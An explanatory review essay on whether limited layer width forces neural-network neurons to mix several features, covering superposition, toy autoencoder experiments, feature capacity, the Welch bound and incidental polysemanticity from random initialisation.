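# Does limited width force neural networks to mix concepts in single neurons, and can training constraints replace extra neurons?

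## What it means for a neuron to mix concepts, and why width is blamed

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a stack of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. In many networks this function is the ReLU, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "responds" to an input when its activation on that input is high. The activations of a whole layer on one input form a list of numbers called the activation vector. A layer's width is its number of neurons, so a layer of width 500 turns every input into a point in a 500-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

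Engineers choose a network's width and training sets its weights, but nobody decides in advance what a given neuron will respond to. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. They use the term "feature" for a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a curve" or "is written in French". A stricter definition is hard to find. In the influential *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three and lean towards the last, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They concede that this is slightly circular. The circularity is a serious problem when asking whether wider networks have neurons that mix fewer concepts, because the definition assumes that they do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature without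 any assumption about width, as a geometric structure among the activations that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on how the network handles it.

### Why researchers want one neuron for one feature

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) traces the hope of reading a network neuron by neuron to the "neuron doctrine", which dominated neuroscience for about a century. Researchers guided by this doctrine found cells in the frog's retina that detect small moving patches and cells in the visual cortex that detect edges. Researchers later found similar units in artificial networks, such as neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that respond almost only to curves.

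If every neuron were like that, a list of the neurons would also be a list of the features. The weights would be readable too, since a large positive weight from a "floppy ear" neuron to a "dog head" neuron has an obvious meaning. Elhage and colleagues want such a list for safety reasons. To claim that a network has no mechanism for deceiving people, a researcher has to survey everything the network represents, which a complete list of features would make possible.

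Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Black and colleagues show a neuron late in InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles (and maybe boats), and a well-known neuron in the same network responds to cats and cars. In GPT2-Medium, a language model from 2019, they show a neuron that responds to commas in lists, adjectives like "small" and "lame", and some prepositions. A large outgoing weight from such a neuron could relate to any of the features it responds to.

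Researchers usually identify polysemantic neurons by collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and noticing that they fall into unrelated groups. This is fairly weak evidence, because people easily see themes in a handful of examples. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which random directions in activation space yielded coherent-looking themes about as often as trained neurons did. Under Barez and colleagues' stricter definition, a neuron is polysemantic only if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and changing its activation alters the network's behaviour on both.

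### Mixed neurons without superposition

Superposition differs from polysemanticity, although people often use the two words interchangeably. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all at right angles. A feature's direction is the way the activation vector moves as the feature gets stronger.

Shi and colleagues use an example with two neurons to separate the two ideas. Suppose the feature "curved" moves the activation vector along the axis of neuron 1, and the feature "red" moves it along the axis of neuron 2. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes "curved" point along (0.71, 0.71) and "red" along (−0.71, 0.71). A curved grey object then gives both neurons the value 0.71, and a straight red object gives them −0.71 and 0.71. Each neuron now varies with both features, so both are polysemantic.

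Yet the layer has lost no information. We can read a feature by multiplying the activation vector by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. For the curved grey object this gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for "curved" and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 for "red", both correct. The layer has two dimensions for two features, and their directions are at right angles, so there is no superposition and no interference, which is the error that an overlapping feature causes when we read another. Rotating the axes back also recovers the two features separately.

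If we add a third feature, "striped", the three directions cannot all be at right angles in a plane. The most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart. A curved object that is neither red nor striped then gives a reading of 1 for "curved" and −½ for each of the others. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, which makes the answer exact again. But if all three features are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no method of reading can distinguish the object from one with none of the features. Representing three features in two dimensions this way is called superposition, and the features are readable as long as they seldom occur together. Rotating the axes cannot give each feature its own axis, because there are only two axes.

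So superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but they can also come from rotation or from the computation itself. For example, a layer that has to multiply two numbers x and y can use their sum and difference, since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4. Neurons that track x + y and x − y will respond to both numbers, no matter how many spare neurons the layer has.

We have reason to expect networks to avoid a mere rotation when a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, because the neuron axes are then no longer interchangeable with other axes. In the rotated example, a fully red object gives (−0.71, 0.71), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0.71). An object that is half curved and half red also gives (0, 0.71), so the layer's output no longer distinguishes the two. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer whose neuron axes differ from other axes in this way has a privileged basis, and they argue that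 this encourages features to line up with neurons. They stress that features often fail to line up even in such layers, and the width explanation tries to account for this failure.

### The width explanation

Put simply, the explanation is that a network can use more features than a layer has neurons, so features have to share neurons.

Elhage and colleagues use geometry to explain how features can share neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, overlapping features rarely interfere, and the network gains more from the extra features than it loses in errors. In their account, the network is a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. Recent papers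 still take this view. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a polysemantic network as a highly compressed approximation of a far larger monosemantic one, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) calls the limited number of neurons the "primary reason" for polysemanticity.

A layer of five neurons cannot give each of seven features its own neuron, but it is much less certain that a shortage of neurons causes the mixing researchers observe. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and point out that finding polysemantic neurons does not establish it. Such neurons could also result from rotation, from redundancy that a network acquires when noise during training makes single neurons unreliable, or from incidental polysemanticity, in which random initialisation and training dynamics produce mixing even though there are enough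 neurons for every feature. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. The evidence therefore does not support calling a shortage of neurons the "primary reason" for mixing.

A very small example shows that neuron count and mixing can be only loosely connected. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) compares classifiers whose input is a point in the plane. Two were built by hand. The first has four neurons in its first layer, which separately detect x above zero, x below zero, y above zero and y below zero. The second has three first-layer neurons, each of which responds to a combination of the two coordinates. Their accuracies are 0.997 and 0.999 respectively, so mixing did not reduce accuracy. When the four-neuron design was trained instead of built by hand, two of the four neurons mixed both coordinates. In the trained three-neuron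 network, only one did. These are single toy networks and prove little about large ones, but they show that a solution without mixing can exist at a given width without training finding it.

### Three questions about width and constraints

The explanation suggests either adding neurons or keeping the same width and constraining training so that features stay separate. Whether either remedy works depends on three questions that are easy to confuse.

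A narrow layer doesn't have to mix features, because it can leave some out. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, a single dimension and two features, each present independently with probability p. The layer can store one feature perfectly and ignore the other, which gives an expected squared error of p. It can also store them in opposite directions, one as positive values and the other as negative, which causes errors only when both are present and gives an expected squared error of 2p². When p is 0.1, the error is 0.02 for sharing and 0.1 for omission. When p is above 0.5, omission gives the lower error. A shortage of width therefore forces a choice between sharing and omission, and how often the features occur affects which works better.

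The advice to add neurons assumes that enough width removes mixing, which does not follow even if narrow layers force mixing. A wider network might give each of its old features its own neuron, but it might also learn new, rarer features and mix concepts as much as before. Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would disappear with scale, affect a constant share of the features, or grow. It is also hard to say how much width is enough, because nobody knows how many features a realistic network has, and because the width needed depends on what the layer has to do. In the theoretical results that Shi and colleagues collect, a layer can store the values of sparse yes-or-no features in far fewer dimensions than a network needs to compute them.

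Researchers have tried to remove mixing without widening the network by using penalties on activation, networks in which most weights are exactly zero, and training on counterfactual targets. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (2026) is a recent example of counterfactual training. It replaces the part of the representation that stands for one subskill with the same part from another person, and requires the predicted behaviour to change in that subskill alone. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy networks with a penalty on the total size of the activations, but the networks then had a higher loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

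A training constraint substitutes for width only if the constrained network matches a wider, unconstrained network in both feature separation and task performance. Performance matters here because a network can reduce mixing by ignoring most features. Testing for substitution requires comparing a constrained narrow network with an unconstrained wide one, using the same measure of mixing for both. Preferably, the test also includes an unconstrained narrow network to show what the constraint changed. Without the wide network, an experiment can show that a constraint separates features, but not that it can replace extra neurons.

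Elhage and colleagues gave a reason to expect that training constraints can't replace extra neurons. They guessed that a network of n polysemantic neurons performs about as well as a monosemantic one with kn neurons, for some k well above 1. If so, a network trained not to mix concepts would need about k times as many neurons to perform as well as one that can. They also noted that this comparison treats neurons as the scarce resource, when the limit in practice is computation.

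### What "capacity" counts

Saying that a network lacks capacity can mean several things. Shi and colleagues tabulate seven quantities, one of which, feature capacity, matters here. The number of neurons and the number of non-zero weights, two simpler counts that are not in their table, also matter.

In an ordinary layer, every neuron connects to every input, so adding neurons adds weights in proportion. If a wider layer performs better, the cause could be the extra neurons or the extra weights. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*. They trained a network with eight hidden neurons to detect whether an input satisfied at least one of eight clauses, each of which required four particular variables to be true. Then they split every neuron in two, divided its input connections between the halves, trimmed the smallest weights to keep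 the total number constant, and trained the network further. With the same further training, the original network reached 78.7% accuracy. The split network reached 99.4% when the division kept each clause's variables together and 88.7% when the division was random.

So the number of neurons matters even when the number of non-zero weights stays the same. However, the original network already had eight neurons for eight clauses, so it had trouble even with enough neurons to give each clause its own. Doubling the neurons while keeping the total number of non-zero weights fixed also halves the connections per neuron, on average. Because the intervention adds width and weight sparsity at the same time, it is hard to use as evidence for either remedy alone.

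Feature capacity describes the geometry instead. It is the fraction of one dimension that a feature has to itself, from 0 for a feature that the layer does not represent to 1 for a feature with its own dimension. The calculation compares the length of a feature's direction with its overlaps with all the others. The capacities of all features in a layer add up to at most the number of dimensions. For example, three directions at 120 degrees to each other have a capacity of ⅔ each, which uses up both dimensions. The two features in the rotated example have a capacity of 1 each, although both neurons are polysemantic, because capacity depends only on the features' lengths and the angles between them, and rotation changes neither. A rise in feature capacity therefore means less interference between features, but whether the neurons have become easier to read needs a separate measurement.

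## Small autoencoders given more features than dimensions

Nobody has a full list of the features in a trained image classifier or language model, so nobody can count how many a layer leaves out. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by making up the features. They generated lists of random numbers, treated each position in the list as a feature, and trained a very small autoencoder (a network that reproduces its input) whose middle layer had fewer dimensions than there were features. Because they had chosen the features, they could check which ones the narrow layer kept, which overlapped and which were missing.

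### The model and its loss

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero (absent) with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. With S = 0 every feature is present in every input, and with S = 0.99 each is present in about one input in a hundred. In most experiments the features occur independently and have the same S.

A table of weights W, with d rows and n columns, turns x into the hidden vector h = Wx, which has only d entries. Column i of the table, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The network then rebuilds the list with the same weights:

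x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Before the bias b and the ReLU, entry i of the output is the reading of feature i along its own direction, Wᵢ. It consists of the signal, xᵢ(Wᵢ·Wᵢ), plus interference, which is a term xⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ) for every other feature j. A slightly negative bias cancels small amounts of positive interference for a feature that shares space with others. If the layer does not represent a feature at all, a positive bias makes the output equal to the feature's average value, which is the best guess available.

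Training lowers the squared error, averaged over inputs and weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Importance represents how useful a feature is to a real task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful to a network that tells dog breeds apart. One set of runs used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before it.

As a control, Elhage and colleagues considered the same network without the final ReLU. It represents the five most important features at right angles and ignores the other 15, however sparse the data are. Up to constants, the loss of this linear network is

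Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The left-hand sum falls as more features get full-length directions, and the right-hand sum rises as directions overlap. Once the dimensions are used up, adding another feature never lowers the total.

With the ReLU, the network reached the same solution on dense data. On sparser data it represented more than five features, and the less important ones were the first to share dimensions. This works because a sparse input usually contains at most one feature, and the ReLU then removes any negative interference. Negative overlap therefore adds no error until two overlapping features occur in the same input, so these networks often represent pairs of features as opposite directions.

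### Dropping, sharing and dedicating

In one experiment, a layer with two dimensions was trained on five features of differing importance, and only the sparsity of the data changed between runs. When the features were present in every input, the layer represented the two most important features, each in its own dimension, and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four features, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions, and left out the least important. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

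Elhage and colleagues studied the case of two features and one dimension to find where one arrangement replaces another. They fixed the importance of one feature at 1, varied the other's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the frequency of both features from every input to one input in a hundred. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They also directly calculated the loss of three solutions: keeping only the first feature, keeping only the second, or storing the two in opposite directions. The solution changed abruptly in both the trained networks and the calculation. In the calculation, the change happens where two loss curves cross, which physicists would call a first-order phase change.

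For two equally important yes-or-no features, each present with probability p, sharing a dimension gave a lower loss than dropping one feature when p was below ½. The limit is lower when the features differ in importance. If the first has importance 1 and the second has importance I, the loss is p from dropping the first, Ip from dropping the second and (1 + I)p² from sharing. Sharing therefore has the lowest loss when p is below both I/(1 + I) and 1/(1 + I). If one feature is ten times as important as the other, p must be below 1/11.

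A feature can also be merged with another. When two features a and b always occur together and there is room for only one, the layer stores their combination (a + b)/√2 and loses the difference between them. According to Shi and colleagues, Tom McGrath found by exact calculation that something similar can happen even with independent features. In the version without a bias, two important features that occur often can end up pointing the same way in the single dimension. A merged direction doesn't represent either feature cleanly, even though it overlaps with nothing else.

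Which features share dimensions also depends on which ones occur together. In the toy networks, features that tended to appear together had directions at right angles where there was room, and features that never appeared together had opposite directions. When two sets of ten co-occurring features shared ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly at right angles and the overlap was between the sets. A researcher who looked only at inputs containing one of the sets would find very little superposition in that layer.

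#### From directions to neurons

The autoencoder's hidden layer has no activation function, so its axes are no more special than any other directions, and the results so far don't concern neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer too, using ten features and five neurons. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

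When features were present in about half of inputs or more, each of the five neurons responded to a single feature and the other five features were lost. When features were present in 20 to 50% of inputs, three neurons still responded to one feature each, and the remaining two encoded three features between them. At 5 to 8%, all five neurons were polysemantic and together encoded eight features. At 4% or less, each of the ten features corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

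This is fairly direct evidence against the simplest form of the width explanation. On dense data, the best network with five neurons for ten features didn't mix features in any neuron. A shortage of neurons led to mixing only when the features were also rare enough that sharing neurons worked better than leaving some features out. But this result comes from the best of 1,000 runs, and ordinary training often stops at a worse solution. The task is also artificial, since the hidden ReLU doesn't help copy the input.

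A further experiment dealt with the last problem by training the network to output the absolute value of each feature, with inputs between −1 and 1. A network of this type needs two neurons to do that exactly for one feature, one for positive values and one for negative values. With 100 features and 40 neurons, dedicated neurons could handle only 20 features exactly. All the neurons were monosemantic when features were present in 30% of inputs or more. A few mixed features slightly at 10%, and all mixed them heavily at 0.1%. In between, the neurons for the most important features stayed dedicated while others mixed features. Researchers find both kinds of neuron together in real networks too.

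#### What doubling the dimensions did

The toy networks are also relevant to the advice to add neurons. In one series, the networks had 30 dimensions for 400 equally important features. Elhage and colleagues report that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned, as long as there were far more features than dimensions. Each feature still got the same fraction of a dimension. The extra width let the network represent features that the narrower layer had dropped, but it did not separate the existing features any better.

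### How a layer divides up its dimensions

A feature's fraction of a dimension is its feature capacity. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define it as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. If no other direction overlaps with Wᵢ, the top and bottom are equal and Cᵢ = 1. For two opposite directions of equal length, Cᵢ = 1/(1 + 1) = ½. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name feature dimensionality.

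Why the capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions, d, takes a short proof. Put all the overlaps Gᵢⱼ = Wᵢ·Wⱼ into an n-by-n table G. Let P be the matrix that projects onto the space spanned by the rows of W, a space with at most d dimensions. Then GP = G, so Gᵢᵢ = Σⱼ GᵢⱼPⱼᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares, which gives

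Gᵢᵢ² ≤ (Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ²)(Σⱼ Pⱼᵢ²) = (Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ²)Pᵢᵢ

The last step holds because projecting twice is the same as projecting once. Dividing by Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ² gives Cᵢ ≤ Pᵢᵢ, and the diagonal entries of a projection add up to the number of dimensions it projects onto. So the total capacity is at most d for any choice of directions.

The layer has a fixed total capacity to divide among its features. Suppose two features each have part of a dimension, and a little more capacity would reduce the loss more for one than for the other. Moving a little capacity to that feature would then lower the loss, so the layer was not at its optimum. Scherlis and colleagues conclude that at the optimum, all features with partial capacity have the same marginal loss reduction, meaning the loss saved by a small extra amount of capacity. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would save less than this, and it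 gets a whole dimension if its marginal loss reduction is still higher at that point. The argument assumes that extra capacity never increases the loss, and that for every permitted division of the total, some set of directions produces it.

Features should share capacity only if a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for each of them. That condition isn't sufficient, because sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each increase in a feature's capacity makes the next increase more valuable, the best division is all or nothing.

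#### A model with an exact answer

Scherlis and colleagues then work out the whole allocation for a small network that has to compute Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², a weighted sum of squared features, using fewer squaring neurons than features. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and vᵢ acts as the importance. What matters about their distribution is the kurtosis k, the average of xᵢ⁴, which is large for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally far from zero. Writing ℓᵢ for the squared length of Wᵢ, the expected loss is

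(k − 1) Σᵢ(ℓᵢ − vᵢ)² − 2 Σᵢ ℓᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ ℓᵢ²/Cᵢ

Interference affects the loss only through the capacities, and the marginal loss reduction for feature i is 2ℓᵢ²/Cᵢ². A feature shares dimensions when its importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ is a threshold set by the total capacity available. Below that range the layer drops the feature, and above it the feature gets its own dimension. When k is 3 or less the range is empty, so the d most important features each get their own dimension and the layer drops the rest. If a feature is present with probability p and its values when present are uniformly distributed around zero, k = 9/(5p), so sharing can occur only when p is below 0.6.

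The formulas allow a comparison between changing the width and changing the data. Take six features, five with importance 1 and one with importance V:

| Dimensions | Share of inputs with a given feature | The odd feature is dropped if V is below | It gets its own dimension if V is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 0.36 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.04 | 2.42 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.25 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 1.24 |

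Two extra dimensions make it much easier for the odd feature to get a dimension of its own, but eliminating sharing would take a sixth dimension. Making the features rarer widens the range of importance over which the odd feature shares, mainly because the layer then represents features it would otherwise drop.

How much a feature's importance keeps it from sharing dimensions depends on the network. Scherlis and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced squaring with either ReLU or GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU. But in Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder, which had six features in three dimensions, a feature could share dimensions even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest.

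The two networks also group their features differently, although their total capacity is the same. The autoencoder tends to split its features into small, non-overlapping groups, such as opposite pairs. In the squaring network, all the features that share dimensions form one large group. Small groups make it possible to choose neuron axes so that each neuron mixes only a few features, but a large group forces neurons to mix many.

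### The pentagon and the Welch bound

Five directions of length 1 in a plane, 72 degrees apart, are a good test case because every quantity is easy to calculate. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for non-neighbours. The squares are about 0.095 and 0.655. Each direction has two neighbours and two non-neighbours, so its squared overlaps with the others add up to 1.5. Its capacity is therefore 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4, and the five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. The mean squared overlap is 1.5/4 = 0.375.

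No other arrangement of five unit directions in a plane has a lower mean. For r directions of length 1 in d dimensions, with r greater than d, the Welch bound (published by Lloyd Welch in 1974) puts the mean squared overlap at no less than

(r − d) / (d(r − 1))

With r = 5 and d = 2, the bound is 3/8, or 0.375, which the pentagon meets exactly. Shi and colleagues sketch why the bound holds. The r-by-r table of overlaps has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to r. At most d of them are non-zero, so their squares add up to at least r²/d, the sum when d eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of the squares of all the table's entries. Subtracting the r ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries, r(r − 1), gives the formula.

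Under a stricter version of the bound, the worst pair must overlap by at least the square root of the same number, which is 0.61 here. The pentagon is as good as possible on average, but its worst pairs overlap by 0.81, which is above that minimum.

Features crowded into two dimensions overlap heavily on average, but real layers are much wider. For 8,192 directions in 1,024 dimensions, the lower bound on the mean squared overlap is 7,168/(1,024 × 8,191), or about 0.00085, which corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.03 and an angle of about 88 degrees. Sixteen directions in two dimensions also put eight features in each dimension, but their mean squared overlap can't go below 0.47. At the bound, an evenly spread feature has a capacity of ⅛ in both layers, because capacity depends on the sum of a feature's squared overlaps with all the others. In the wide layer, that sum comes from thousands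 of tiny overlaps.

The effect of these small overlaps depends on how many features are present at once. Suppose 20 other features are present at strength 1 and their errors have random signs. The typical error in reading a feature is then about √(20 × 0.00085), or 0.13, against a signal of 1. If all 8,191 others are present, the error is about 2.6, more than twice the signal. So even in high dimensions, features can share dimensions with little error only if few are present at once. These figures assume the best possible arrangement, which training may not find.

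### What a constraint can change at a fixed width

A penalty on activations, a limit on the number of connections or a different training target doesn't change a layer's number of dimensions, d. If the layer represents more than d features, some of them overlap. If a constraint removes all the overlap, at most d features remain, and the rest have been dropped or merged. At fixed width, a constraint can therefore only change which features get one of the d orthogonal directions.

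In the six-feature example, with three dimensions, equal importance and each feature present in 20% of inputs, every feature has a capacity of 0.5. Changing the training loss to make one feature about 1.8 times as important as the others gives that feature a full dimension and leaves two dimensions for the other five, or 0.4 each. Measuring only the favoured feature would show its gain but miss the loss of capacity in the other five.

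Elhage and colleagues studied a network that represented five features in two dimensions, with each feature present in 5% of inputs. As the researchers made one feature rarer, the pentagon formed by the five features deformed and left that feature less space. When it was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the best solution dropped it and rearranged the other four as two opposite pairs. This raised the capacity of each remaining feature from about 0.4 to 0.5.

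A constraint can sometimes separate features without hurting performance. If two features point the same way while a second dimension is unused, their capacities add up to 1 out of a possible 2, and a constraint can move them apart without taking capacity from other features. A constraint could do the same in cases of incidental polysemanticity, where networks mix features although they have neurons to spare. Features in a rotated layer don't overlap, so a constraint could line them up with neurons without dropping any. Dropping a feature also does no harm if the task doesn't need it. The argument therefore applies fully only to a layer that has no spare capacity and whose features all help with the task.

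Elhage and colleagues tried adversarial training, which exposes a network to inputs altered to cause the largest errors. Such attacks exploit interference between overlapping features, and the toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition increased. Training against the attacks reduced superposition, but removed it completely only when the attacks reached 80% of the size of the input. The researchers expected networks made robust this way to perform worse, because with less overlap they would represent fewer features.

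A full layer needs more dimensions to represent more features without superposition, but computation need not grow in proportion. Elhage and colleagues point to mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into blocks and run only some of the blocks on each input. A model that runs one block in k can have about k times as many neurons for a similar amount of computation. They present this as an untested idea that might make a competitive network without superposition possible.

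### When sharing pays, and how much width reading takes

The results so far come from small trained networks and from models simple enough to solve, but mathematicians have since proved more general statements. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) study how much a network gains by letting directions overlap, measured by how far its loss falls below that of a network that always outputs zero. Their autoencoder resembles the original, but its features are equally important and have values symmetric around zero, and the network has no bias and uses an odd power, such as the cube, in place of the ReLU.

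If the directions must be orthogonal, the best reduction is proportional to pd, where p is the probability that a feature is present. If they may overlap and the activation function is the m-th power, the best reduction is proportional to pdᵐ, provided p is no larger than about 1/dᵐ and there are more than dᵐ features. When m = 3, doubling the width d doubles the reduction for orthogonal directions and multiplies it by eight for overlapping ones. When m = 1, the network is linear and allowing overlap does not improve the reduction, which agrees with the control experiment.

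In this model, then, forbidding overlap does more harm as width grows. A wider layer still does better by sharing dimensions among features, as long as rare features outnumber its dimensions by a large enough margin. That fits the toy networks that learned twice as many features when given twice the dimensions. The theorem is less informative about moderately sparse data, where its upper and lower bounds are further apart. Simulations with 6,000 features in 10 and 15 dimensions followed the predicted line when features were very rare and were inconclusive otherwise. The proof also does not cover the ReLU.

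A low average error doesn't guarantee that the right features can be read from a given input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for features that are either present or absent. It keeps the ReLU and the bias, and gives an exact criterion for when the output is positive for the features that are present and no others. In one example, 50 features share 25 dimensions, and every pair of feature directions has a dot product of 1/7 or −1/7. The criterion guarantees that the network reads every set of up to three features correctly. Some sets of four fail, although the network reads at least one set of six correctly.

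The gap between how many features can always be read at once and how many can usually be read grows with the width d. In arrangements like this one, where all overlaps are the same size, the number that can always be read grows like √d. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that if features occur at random and their directions are evenly spread with small overlaps, the answer is very likely to be right with an average of up to order d/log n features present. Reading k features at once therefore takes a width of about k² in the worst case and about k log n in the random case.

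These growth rates omit constants that matter at realistic sizes. If 8,192 features are evenly spread in 1,024 dimensions and no overlap exceeds 1/32, which is close to the best possible, the worst-case criterion covers every set of 16 features. The theorem for random features, with a 99% chance of success, covers an average of fewer than four. Random sets can't be harder than the worst ones, so the theorem's bound is looser than necessary at this size, and it improves on the worst-case criterion only in much wider layers.

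The required width also depends on how the features are read. Shi and colleagues summarise a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues that if one fixed linear map must read every feature, whichever k features are present, the width must grow nearly as k². A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation vector can work with a width of order k log(n/k), where n is the total number of features. Doubling the number of features present therefore roughly quadruples the required width for the linear map and roughly doubles it for the decoder. The total number of features matters much less, because it enters only through a logarithm. The survey also reports a limit on computing new features, rather than storing them. In one family of yes-or-no tasks, d neurons can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features.

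When n independent features that vary in every input share d dimensions, the best linear readout leaves as much total error as storing d of them perfectly and dropping the other n − d. Sparsity helps only when the readout is nonlinear. For two yes-or-no features stored in opposite directions in one dimension, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The share explained by a ReLU approaches 100% as they become rarer. A researcher using a linear probe (a linear map trained to predict a feature from the activations) could therefore mistake a shared feature for one that the layer has partly lost.

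## Networks that mix features although they have neurons to spare

The autoencoders in the last section had too few dimensions for their features. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) studied a network with at least as many neurons as features. Some of its neurons still came to represent two unrelated features, an outcome the team named incidental polysemanticity. Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, gives the derivation and the experiments.

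### A layer with room for every feature

The network is Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder without the biases. It has n features and m neurons, with m at least as large as n. Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1, so the hidden activations for feature i are simply its direction Wᵢ. Training also includes an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute activations, multiplied by a small constant λ, to the loss:

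L = Σᵢ [(1 − Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |Wᵢₖ|]

Here Wᵢₖ is the weight between feature i and neuron k. The reconstruction is perfect when every direction has length 1 and no two directions have a positive overlap.

A network can give each feature its own neuron, with a weight of 1, or put two features on the same neuron, one with weight 1 and the other with weight −1. The overlap between the paired features is −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. The penalty is λ per feature in both cases, so the two arrangements have the same loss. A third feature can't share the neuron, because its weight would have the same sign as one of theirs.

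Two features that share a neuron in this way each have a feature capacity of ½, even though most of the layer's dimensions may be empty. Overlap let the narrow autoencoders represent extra features, but here it has no benefit, though it also does no harm on these data.

### How two features end up on one neuron

The weights start as random numbers with a typical size of about 1/√m, so each feature is spread thinly over all the neurons. Leaving aside interference and a constant factor, gradient descent then changes each weight at the rate

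(1 − Wᵢ·Wᵢ)Wᵢₖ − λ sign(Wᵢₖ)

The reconstruction error makes weights grow in proportion to their size, while the penalty shrinks them all at the same rate. Weights above λ/(1 − Wᵢ·Wᵢ) grow and weights below it shrink. For example, if λ is 0.001 and Wᵢ·Wᵢ, the squared length of the feature's direction, is 0.99, the threshold is 0.1. A weight of 0.2 then grows at 0.001 per unit of training time, and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at 0.0005. As the feature becomes concentrated in fewer neurons, the squared length approaches 1 and the threshold rises, until only one weight is left. The team calls this a winner-take-all dynamic. They estimate that the number of neurons still involved falls as 1/(λt)², where t is training time, and reaches one when t is about 1/λ.

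The neuron that keeps a feature is usually the one that had the largest weight for it at the start. Interference has little effect on this, because random directions in a wide layer overlap only slightly. It becomes important when two features have their largest weights on the same neuron. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere, which pushes both weights down, and at least one soon drops to zero. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference and both features stay on the neuron.

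Further training doesn't separate such a pair, because the L1 penalty creates a barrier between the mixed solution and the clean one. To move gradually to an empty neuron, a feature would need weights on two neurons at once. A direction of length 1 split evenly between two neurons has weights of 0.71 each, which sum to 1.41, so the penalty would be 41% higher halfway through the move.

### How many collisions to expect

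In a network with n = 256 features and m = 4,096 neurons, any two features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2, or 32,640, pairs of features, so about eight pairs should collide, or roughly n²/2m. Half of those pairs have opposite signs and stay together, while the other collisions resolve. This leaves about four polysemantic neurons, or n²/4m, which is the formula in *Incidental polysemanticity*.

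The team trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons was proportional to n²/m, as predicted, and the constant of ¼ was fairly accurate. For 256 features, the formulas give:

| Neurons | Colliding pairs | Neurons with two features | Features that share a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 | 12.5% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 | 3% |
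| 65,536 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2% |

The last row is an extrapolation beyond the widths that the team tried.

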